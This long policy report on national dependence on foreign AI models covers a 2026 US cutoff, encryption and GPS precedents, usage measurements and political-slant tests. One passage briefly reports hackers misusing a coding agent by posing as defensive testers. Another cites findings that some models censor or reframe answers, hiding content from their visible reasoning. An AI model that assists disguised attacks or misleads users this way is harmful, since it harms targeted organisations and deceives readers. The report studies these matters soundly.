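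The European Parliament had already replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft. Nolan links these moves to a broader distrust of Washington after unexpected tariffs and demands that Denmark give up Greenland. European governments have switched first where a decent substitute existed. For frontier models, Europe's only serious candidate is Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones. Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion when the order came, but a report of talks four days after the cutoff is weak evidence of its effect.

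Others used the order to support policies they already favoured. The French and German governments called for European AI sovereignty at a Paris technology fair (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). The French AI and Digital Council's note *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards normalising such cutoffs. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the central question for national security was now "a question of our AI capability". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

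Few of these remedies would help a poorer country. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined some of the G7 discussions as guests, and Kenya is the least likely of the four to train its own frontier model. Its realistic protection is a second foreign supplier or downloaded model weights. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, particularly since people can run the open ones "with relatively little risk". But he thought no other country had enough data centres and chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

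#### Was it a kill switch?

Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the term, arguing that the order may have been justified or clumsy but wasn't a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Elly Rostoum argues that the United States showed it can use access to AI as a foreign policy tool on its own, with immediate effect worldwide.

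Christakis seems right about the purpose, since Washington demanded nothing from Europe. But Rostoum is right about whether a cutoff can happen again, which matters more to a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on a backup than why this one happened. An accidental cutoff may even be more worrying than a deliberate one, because a country can't avoid it by staying on good terms with Washington.

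#### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

None of these speeches cancelled a contract or changed a budget. Macron's promise will become evidence that the cutoff changed French spending once the French parliament approves the money and someone spends it on a model that a ministry then uses. Even then, an analyst would have to show that France wouldn't have spent the money anyway, which is hard because it was funding Mistral's customers and computing long before June.

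Figures on the use of Chinese models are also hard to interpret, because Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about two weeks after the order ended. A government or company that switched to it in August might have feared another cutoff, or might have wanted a better free model. Moonshot can't have built K3 in response to the order, because training a model of that size takes far more than a month. The best evidence that the cutoff changed buyers' decisions would be a tender, written after June, that requires a fallback model or lets the buyer end the contract if a foreign government interrupts the service.

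### Companies that turn customers away

Companies refuse customers, mostly in China, without any government order. OpenAI never officially offered its services there, but many Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Within days Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering free credits and help with switching to their models. Some Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

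Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operated, so a Chinese group could no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Beijing could compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Anthropic's models to improve their own. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu again courted the users who lost access. ByteDance's coding tool Trae removed Claude from its international version that November but kept models from OpenAI and Google, so its users could still use American models.

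Neither company asked the Chinese government for anything, so Beijing had no demand to comply with. The refusals sent customers to substitutes and gave Chinese developers publicity. They probably did less to improve Chinese models, because Chinese laboratories already had strong reasons to catch up and the American chip controls were a much larger obstacle than the loss of an API.

The refusals also failed to keep out some of the people they were aimed at. In the same month that Anthropic tightened its rule, it detected a hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations by passing the work off as defensive testing. An ownership rule stops honest companies with a Chinese parent, but people willing to lie about who they are can get past it. The cybersecurity experts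 made much the same complaint about the June order.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Until late 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a munition, which made it hard for companies to export anything but weakened products. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message that used the export version in eight days, mostly on idle workstations.

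Unlike the June 2026 order, these controls came with demands. From the end of 1996 the government let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. It also pressed other governments to adopt the idea. Most were unenthusiastic, and the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, didn't endorse it in the guidelines it agreed in March 1997. Washington had more success in December 1998, when the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, accepted limits on strong encryption in mass-market products. The United States largely gave up its own export controls on encryption barely a year later.

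By then foreigners had plenty of alternatives to American encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Two Australian programmers had written SSLeay, a free encryption library that later became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, while industry pressed for the controls to be removed.

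US export controls on encryption did not fail completely. Millions of people outside the United States used browsers with weak 40-bit encryption for years, because most users accept whatever the software gives them. Restricting access can therefore work on most users long after determined ones have found a way around it. It can also do lasting damage at home. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could force many websites and browsers, including American ones, to fall back on the old export-grade keys.

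Anyone can copy published weights for almost nothing, as with encryption software. In 1995, MIT Press printed the whole source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book, which a few volunteers abroad could scan back in. A hosted frontier model such as Mythos 5 can't be copied this way, so someone who wants an equivalent has to train one or wait for another developer to publish one.

### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

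Satellite navigation is more like a hosted model, because the United States owns the satellites and everyone else only receives a signal. The American military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres, until President Bill Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States could still deny the service in a crisis, and argue that this possibility was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

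The United States tried to stop Europe from developing Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers objecting to Galileo, partly because its signals might interfere with military GPS. EU ministers still approved its development the following March. In 2004 they agreed to change the planned signal so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war zone without disrupting their own receivers. The United States obtained this change by negotiating over a technical conflict, not by threatening to switch off GPS.

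American reassurances about GPS came too late to dissuade Europe or China from building their own systems. The United States had stopped degrading the signal under Clinton, before Europe committed to Galileo, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade it. Europe still went ahead, and Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after ministers approved it. China's BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the whole world from 2020.

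Governments had motives besides the fear of losing access to GPS. European governments also wanted work for their space industries and a system under civilian control. Beijing approved BeiDou in 1994, two years before the incident often said to have prompted it, when China supposedly lost track of missiles near Taiwan because of GPS interference. Moscow revived GLONASS, an even older Soviet military project that had decayed. Dependence on an American military signal probably gave each government a strong argument for a system it also wanted for other reasons.

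If AI followed the same course, sovereign frontier models would arrive in the 2040s. However, a country can download a backup model today, which was never possible with a satellite constellation. A downloaded model becomes outdated, whereas one working navigation satellite is about as useful as another.

GPS lost hardly any users to its rivals, but an ordinary phone now receives signals from several systems at once and keeps working if one of them disappears. The United States has therefore lost most of its power to threaten GPS users with a cutoff. A ministry that pays for an American model and keeps Kimi K3 on its own server would have a similar backup, with no change in its daily usage figures.

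## Measurements of who uses whose models

Nobody keeps a register of which models ministries, companies and programmers use, so researchers infer it from downloads, modified copies, paid traffic, data from people's devices and scientific papers. Chinese models lead most counts of open-weight use, but hosted American models still account for a large share of paid and professional use. It is much harder to measure how many users would struggle without a particular country's models.

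### Downloads

On Hugging Face, a download is any request for a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses this definition and lists its flaws. A program that fetches the same model every night for a routine test adds a download each time, while a bank that fetches a model once and serves 50,000 employees from its own machines adds only one. Downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, don't count.

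In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to try to remove the automatic traffic. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For their main comparison, they also excluded models more than a year old, because often only software that nobody has updated still downloads them. For example, one popular program for running models still downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses, for its own tests.

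The best-known figure comes from Hugging Face (2026), which reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share for the same period at 36.5 per cent.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on its site | 41% | 36.5% |
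| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Filtered downloads of models less than a year old | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 leading language models | 56% | 35% |

The shares in the second row are low because individuals and online groups with no clear nationality account for well over half of its downloads. Many of them repackage other people's models, so a download credited to them may well be of a Chinese or American model in a more convenient format. Hugging Face's two percentages leave a much smaller remainder, so it presumably classified these groups differently. Both counts put China only about a tenth ahead. The gap is much wider in Lambert and Brand's count, which excludes image generators and other models that don't produce text.

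Most of that wider gap comes from Alibaba's Qwen, which had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads that Lambert and Brand counted up to March 2026. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, compared with 723 million for American developers. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of downloads, and automated tests inflate the figures for small models most. Lambert and Brand also compared large models with others of similar size and age. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than expected.

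Companies' own figures need checking too. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its AI models in six months (Rai, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026). Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion for Qwen since January, about a third fewer, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba may have counted downloads from other sites. Qwen was far ahead of Google's models (418 million downloads) and Meta's (227 million) on either figure.

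### Derivative models

Making a derivative model takes more effort than downloading one, so it's a better sign that somebody plans to use the original. Hugging Face identifies derivatives by a tag that names the parent model. Counts based on this tag leave out derivatives that companies keep private and include experiments that their makers soon abandoned.

Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models by August 2026, according to its report as quoted by Constellation Research. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year, so the total doesn't depend on surges after launches. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. Part of the difference may come from how derivatives are defined, because Hugging Face's March figure rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its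 tags.

In a Hugging Face table with slightly lower totals, 70 per cent of Qwen's derivatives are adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Google leads in fine-tuned models, with 32,433 to Qwen's 28,908. Qwen's lead is therefore largest in adapters, which are the easiest derivatives to remake for another model because they are usually cheap to train and developers can reuse any training examples they have kept.

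### Traffic and spending on marketplaces

OpenRouter is an American marketplace where programmers can use models from many companies through one account. It publishes the number of tokens that each model processes, which measures use more directly than download counts do. But its figures leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and anyone who runs a model privately. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because OpenRouter has a limited set of users and its usage is skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. OpenRouter is also small. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* compares about 3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter with 140 trillion in China as a whole.

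OpenRouter's traffic had grown to 210 trillion tokens a week by 16–22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, including 65 trillion by a single DeepSeek model. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. This ratio of nearly six to one covers only the top nine models, and the remaining 80 trillion tokens went to models ranked below them.

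Ranking models by spending gives a different result from ranking them by tokens. Writing software to a given design was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of that spending, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1 per cent, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). An OpenRouter analyst quoted by Quartz (2026) said open Chinese models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the leading American ones. If the six Chinese models in November's top nine were 83 per cent cheaper than the three American ones, the two groups would have earned the same revenue. People may also give cheap models bulk jobs they would never pay an expensive model to do, so token counts exaggerate how much valuable work has moved to Chinese models.

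However, some American companies have clearly moved work to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, they sent more than 30 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the share reached a record 58 per cent in mid-July. The June cutoff of Anthropic's models may have contributed to that record, but the shift began four months earlier and is more likely due to price.

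OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Fortune (2026) reported spending data from Ramp, an American company that handles business expenses. In July 2026, 6.1 per cent of Ramp's customers that spent anything on AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. These platforms offer both American and Chinese open models. Ramp's figure misses companies that run open models on their own machines, but it suggests that most American businesses still buy hosted models from the familiar suppliers.

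### National estimates

Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use AI from signals that its software collects. It adjusts these for population, internet access and the kinds of device people own. In March 2026, 63.4 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in Singapore had used a generative AI product, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). That figure combines all suppliers. For DeepSeek alone, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives estimates of its share of the market:

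| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in any of these countries, so DeepSeek has done best where American companies have refused to sell. This is a real effect of withholding models, but Belarus and Cuba use little AI of any kind, so DeepSeek has a large share of a small market there. DeepSeek use was low in North America and Europe.

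Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and attributes this to DeepSeek's free chatbot and its promotion with partners such as Huawei. An Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando (2026) adds that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* (Gardels) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as claiming that Africans use Chinese models "far more than American models". Ng offers no data, and his claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's chatbot estimates, in which no African country is among those with the highest DeepSeek shares. The claim could still be true of the models that African developers build on.

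Microsoft's figures are the best available comparison between countries, but they depend heavily on the adjustments in places where most people go online by phone, and they omit uses such as a ministry running DeepSeek's weights on its own server. Microsoft also sells AI and cloud services that compete with Chinese ones, and stands to gain if the US government worries about DeepSeek in Africa.

### Models in scientific papers

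Scientists usually name the models they use, so their papers are a useful record of deliberate choices. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for model names. Trained classifiers then removed papers whose authors had only mentioned a model or used one to polish the text. This left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a model in their research.

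Dunivin concentrates on papers that use only one family of models. Researchers writing such a paper have to choose a family, whereas a paper that compares many models will include Qwen because other papers do. In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Of those, 61 per cent used a Chinese family, and Qwen made up 83 per cent of the Chinese share. Chinese open-weight models therefore accounted for about 27 per cent of all single-family papers, compared with 44.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models, down from 80.9 per cent in 2023.

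Much of the Chinese models' growth came from China. After adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. The second figure was 0.3 per cent in 2023, so scientists outside China have started using these models too. The split is less certain than the totals because Dunivin could find the country of an author's institution for only about 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

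Hosted American models remain common even among specialists who could run their own. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) found that 47.8 per cent of the language technology papers they examined from since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6 per cent used an open-weight one. Many used both. Usage varied widely among the twenty countries and regions that publish most. France had the lowest share of papers using closed models, at 25 per cent, and Brazil had the lowest share using open-weight models, at 23 per cent.

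### Four countries

#### Uganda

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built Sunflower on Qwen 3 and then used Gemma for newer work. Training costs were about the same for both, according to Munga, so Sunbird chose Gemma for its other advantages, including speech, which matters where many people can't read.

Munga thinks other African developers could switch too if American companies offered competitive products. Sunbird could presumably reuse the most valuable part of its work, its collection of Ugandan text and recordings, with any model. A developer that let a supplier collect and keep the data would have found it harder to leave that supplier.

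#### Singapore

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one based on Qwen, a Chinese model. It did not withdraw the Gemma versions, so SEA-LION now has versions based on both Chinese and American models, though Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents the Qwen release as a sign that the region is embracing Chinese open models.

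A month later, Singapore was also one of the first countries to sign the American-led Pax Silica declaration. The choice of Qwen did not keep Singapore out of a group that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers.

#### Malaysia

Xinhua also reports that Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek, but Malaysia's trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed. The deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, presented the project in May 2025, saying it would combine DeepSeek's model with thousands of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day, after they had attracted attention in Washington.

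The episode is better evidence of how sensitive Chinese chips are than of how much Malaysia uses DeepSeek. The government could distance itself from Huawei's hardware within a day, while any Malaysian company could still download DeepSeek's weights for free.

#### South Korea

South Korea relies heavily on an American provider, more through its people's choices than its government's. It has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. Microsoft estimates that the share of the population using AI rose from 25.9 to 30.7 per cent in the second half of 2025, while DeepSeek's share of use was minimal.

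Better Korean seems to have contributed a lot to ChatGPT's popularity in South Korea. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. A craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli also brought in millions of new users. The government has meanwhile paid for alternatives in case Koreans lose access to ChatGPT. Under a programme that began in mid-2025, it selected five domestic teams, including LG and Naver, to build competitive models. Three Korean models were among those trending on Hugging Face in February 2026.

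Estonia is a clearer case of a government choosing an American supplier. In February 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to bring an educational version of ChatGPT to its secondary schools.

### Whether use amounts to dependence

Heavy use gives a supplier leverage only where switching is hard, and some users have switched easily. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the move saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Meta had 37.4 per cent of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 and almost none a year later, in Lambert and Brand's data. DeepSeek's share fell from nearly 80 per cent in early 2025 to about 40 per cent by the end of the year as Qwen and other Chinese models gained share (Tunguz, 2025).

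These examples probably make switching look easier than it would be for a ministry. A marketplace such as OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch, and lets them do so by changing a line of code. A tax office might have to test the new model, retrain staff and run another tender. No one seems to have published a measurement of what this costs a government.

Other evidence suggests that many users are reluctant to switch models. Tunguz quotes OpenRouter's finding that even drastic price differences don't fully shift demand, and that closed models keep their pricing power in critical uses, though better answers could explain this just as well as switching costs. Llama and Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives of open models through early 2026, even though Meta and Google had released few new models. But a country can lose its position quickly once others publish better models.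 European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024 to 4 per cent two years later.

The best-documented harm from losing access to a model is to scientific research. Companies regularly retire old hosted versions to save money. Dong and colleagues found that 34.3 per cent of the papers that used closed models relied on at least one version that had been shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used was gone, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Researchers could easily choose another model for their next paper, but it would not reproduce the old results. A hospital would face a similar problem if a regulator had approved its software for use with one particular model. Researchers and hospitals can avoid this problem by storing a copy of an open-weight model.

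#### Whose servers run the models

People who use Chinese model weights on rented servers often depend on American companies. OpenRouter, Hugging Face and many of the hosts that serve these models are American.

The balance shifts towards China when the developer also supplies the cloud. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its own cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, and TNW adds that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. A Kenyan company that rents Qwen from Alibaba depends on Alibaba to run it, even though the weights are open. The company could move the same weights to another host, which is easier than replacing the model, but it would still have to move its data and surrounding tools. Download counts don't distinguish this company from one that runs Qwen in its own office, so an analyst estimating Chinese leverage would need Alibaba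 Cloud's sales by country.

Poorer countries may have the least choice of who hosts the models they use. Dong and colleagues found that countries whose researchers used open-weight models more tended to be richer. In each year they examined, an open-weight share ten percentage points higher was associated with a GDP per head 20 to 33 per cent higher. This is only a correlation, and it covers researchers rather than government ministries, but it fits the idea that free weights are most useful to people who can afford the hardware to run them. In 2025, researchers in poorer countries still relied more on older, smaller kinds of language model.

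#### Whether users know or care where a model comes from

In August 2026, developers gave enthusiastic reviews to an anonymous model called Ox Alpha. Fortune reported that the Chinese company Z.ai then confirmed it had built the model and renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash. Three months later it was the third most-used model on OpenRouter, so learning its origin evidently did not deter enough users to prevent wide use. The early reviewers could not have credited China for the model, because they did not yet know who had built it. People who use DeepSeek because it came with a Huawei phone may not have thought about its origin either.

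Some institutions care a great deal about where a model comes from. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek because of security concerns, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations increasingly want alternatives to Chinese models that they can use commercially. In these cases, knowing that a model is Chinese has made people more wary of it, which is roughly the opposite of soft power. Usage counts don't measure what people think of the supplier, so only surveys could show whether a good free model has made its users think better of China.

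## Tests of the political views that models carry

Officials who warn against foreign AI often assume that a widely used model spreads its maker's politics. This would require that the model's answers have a political slant, that users encounter it, and that it shifts their opinions. There is strong evidence that models' answers are slanted, although often not in the direction the maker's nationality would suggest. Evidence that users encounter the slant is patchy, and there is almost no evidence that the slant in foreign models shifts users' opinions.

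### How the tests work

A typical test puts the same questions to several models, varies one feature at a time and scores the answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changed only the country in each request. Chinese models refused considerably more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also stricter about requests that could mobilise people than about criticism, even when the mobilisation would be peaceful and support the government.

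Scoring the answers is the harder part. A program can count refusals by searching for stock phrases, but it will miss an answer that leaves out the main fact. Human readers catch such omissions but work slowly, so many researchers use another language model as the judge, though that model may have its own slant.

Models also refuse political questions for reasons other than censorship. In *Model Audit*, a set of questions about political leaders and institutions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5 per cent. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates censorship from general caution by comparing how models handle ordinary political claims and 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests about the critical claims and 70 per cent of those about the ordinary ones, so its caution evidently had nothing to do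 with China. Political censorship explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models.

### Voting at the United Nations

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model on 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. Each model received the text of the resolution and an instruction not to assume that it represented any country, and could reply only "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

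GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5, Claude 77.8 and DeepSeek 37.8. High support is normal because the Assembly had already adopted every resolution. For comparison, Mexico supported 92.6 per cent and China 84.8.

Chupilkin compared the models with states in two ways. The simpler one counts opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1, and calculates

*S* = 1 − Σ(*m* − *c*)² / (4*N*)

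where *m* and *c* are the votes of the model and the country on each resolution, and *N* is the number of resolutions on which both voted. Perfect agreement gives 1, and constant opposition gives 0. The weakness of this score is that any two voters who say yes to nearly everything look like allies. The second method, which political scientists developed for states, places every voter on a line that roughly measures support for the American-led international order. Resolutions that divide states along that line count for more.

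For 2001 to 2025, the second method placed the three American models closest to Russia among the five permanent members of the Security Council, and the Chinese model DeepSeek closest to France. It placed all four farthest from the United States. GPT-5's average distance was 0.25 from Russia and 2.41 from the United States, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of all positions. The simpler score also placed DeepSeek closest to France and the American models far from the United States, but it placed the American models closest to China rather than Russia.

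These results do not mean that GPT-5 shares Russian aims. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which 187 states backed and two, including the United States, opposed. The resolution calls hunger an outrage but also contains disputed provisions on trade and technology transfer. A model told to represent nobody may respond mainly to the principle about hunger, whereas a government weighs all the provisions against its own interests.

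The models also seem to differ in how readily they support resolutions in general. The United States opposed 2,104 of the resolutions while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them. DeepSeek supported 36 per cent of these and, by Chupilkin's totals, about 39 per cent of the rest. GPT-5 supported 96 per cent of these and 98 per cent of the rest. Neither model's votes depended much on how the great powers had split. Claude's did to some extent, since it supported 65 per cent of these resolutions and about 85 per cent of the rest.

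Chupilkin used one English prompt and took one answer per resolution, so different wording or another language could change the results. A single line also can't show when a model agrees with Russia about development aid but disagrees about Ukraine.

The developer's home region does matter in other tests. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positive each description was. The portrayals differed between Western, Chinese, Russian and Arabic models, and also between languages. The influence of a developer's home media probably shows more in how a model describes politicians than in how it votes on statements of principle.

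### Changing only the endorser

In a second experiment, *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), the same four models rated two invented policies from 0 to 100. One would create a shared customs platform to help small exporters, the other a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the final sentence of each description changed, naming the supporter as the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Each model rated every combination of policy and supporter ten times, then ten more times when asked for a short justification, for a total of 640 ratings.

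| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini, score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini, with reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
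| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

When the models gave only a number, GPT-5 rated a policy 14 points lower with Chinese support than with American support. The gap was 17.5 points for Claude and 35 for Gemini. DeepSeek rated policies about equally across all four endorsers when it gave only a number. When it had to give reasons, it rated policies 13 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, even though its developer is Chinese. A model built to promote Beijing's interests would be unlikely to do this.

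When explaining their scores, the models tended to treat American or European backing as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian backing as a warning about surveillance or data security. Some of this is sensible, since many governments would hesitate to share reports of cyberattacks with Russia. Most of Claude's penalty came from the cyber policy, which lost 27 points when China backed it, compared with 8 for the customs platform. Gemini took 27.5 points off the customs platform too, which is harder to defend.

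A model's political views could affect decisions in a state that receives it. If a trade ministry in Nairobi asked an American model to compare an American proposal with a similar Chinese one, the model might rate the Chinese one lower because of its sponsor. Officials could easily test for this by removing the sponsors' names and asking again.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only two policies, both mild and technical. Ten runs show that a model answers consistently, but the penalties may be quite different for a loan, a port or a military base.

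### Censorship and official narratives

The national pattern is much clearer in tests about China itself. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned events that Chinese censors had suppressed. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

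The gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Chinese law probably accounts for much of it. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". To get approval for public release, a model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent of a 2,000-question test, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the rules, refused least often. But it also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the difference.

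The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tested both whether models refused to answer and whether they repeated official claims. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But the rates were fairly low. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such claims in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

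CAISI had an interest in the results of its tests. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" while his department was promoting American exports. CAISI's finding on censorship is still credible because university researchers without that interest found the same general pattern.

The slant also appears in answers to questions that don't mention China. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Questions about food, geography or education usually got normal answers, except for Taiwan, where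 even a question about cuisine could produce a statement that the island belongs to China.

Claude scored these answers, each question ran only once per language, and the requests went through OpenRouter, where different hosts may add their own instructions. An analyst will probably notice the failures in the answers, such as a paragraph about China in reply to a question about press freedom in Estonia, but omissions are harder to spot. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright, but that its final answers often left out or reframed material from its visible reasoning.

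### Language

On the ten most sensitive topics in the CEIAS test, Chinese messages replaced much of the answer in 24 per cent of English replies and 59 per cent of Mandarin ones. The rate for GLM-5 rose from 8 per cent in English to 62 per cent in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14 per cent in both. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a similar gap for that model. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

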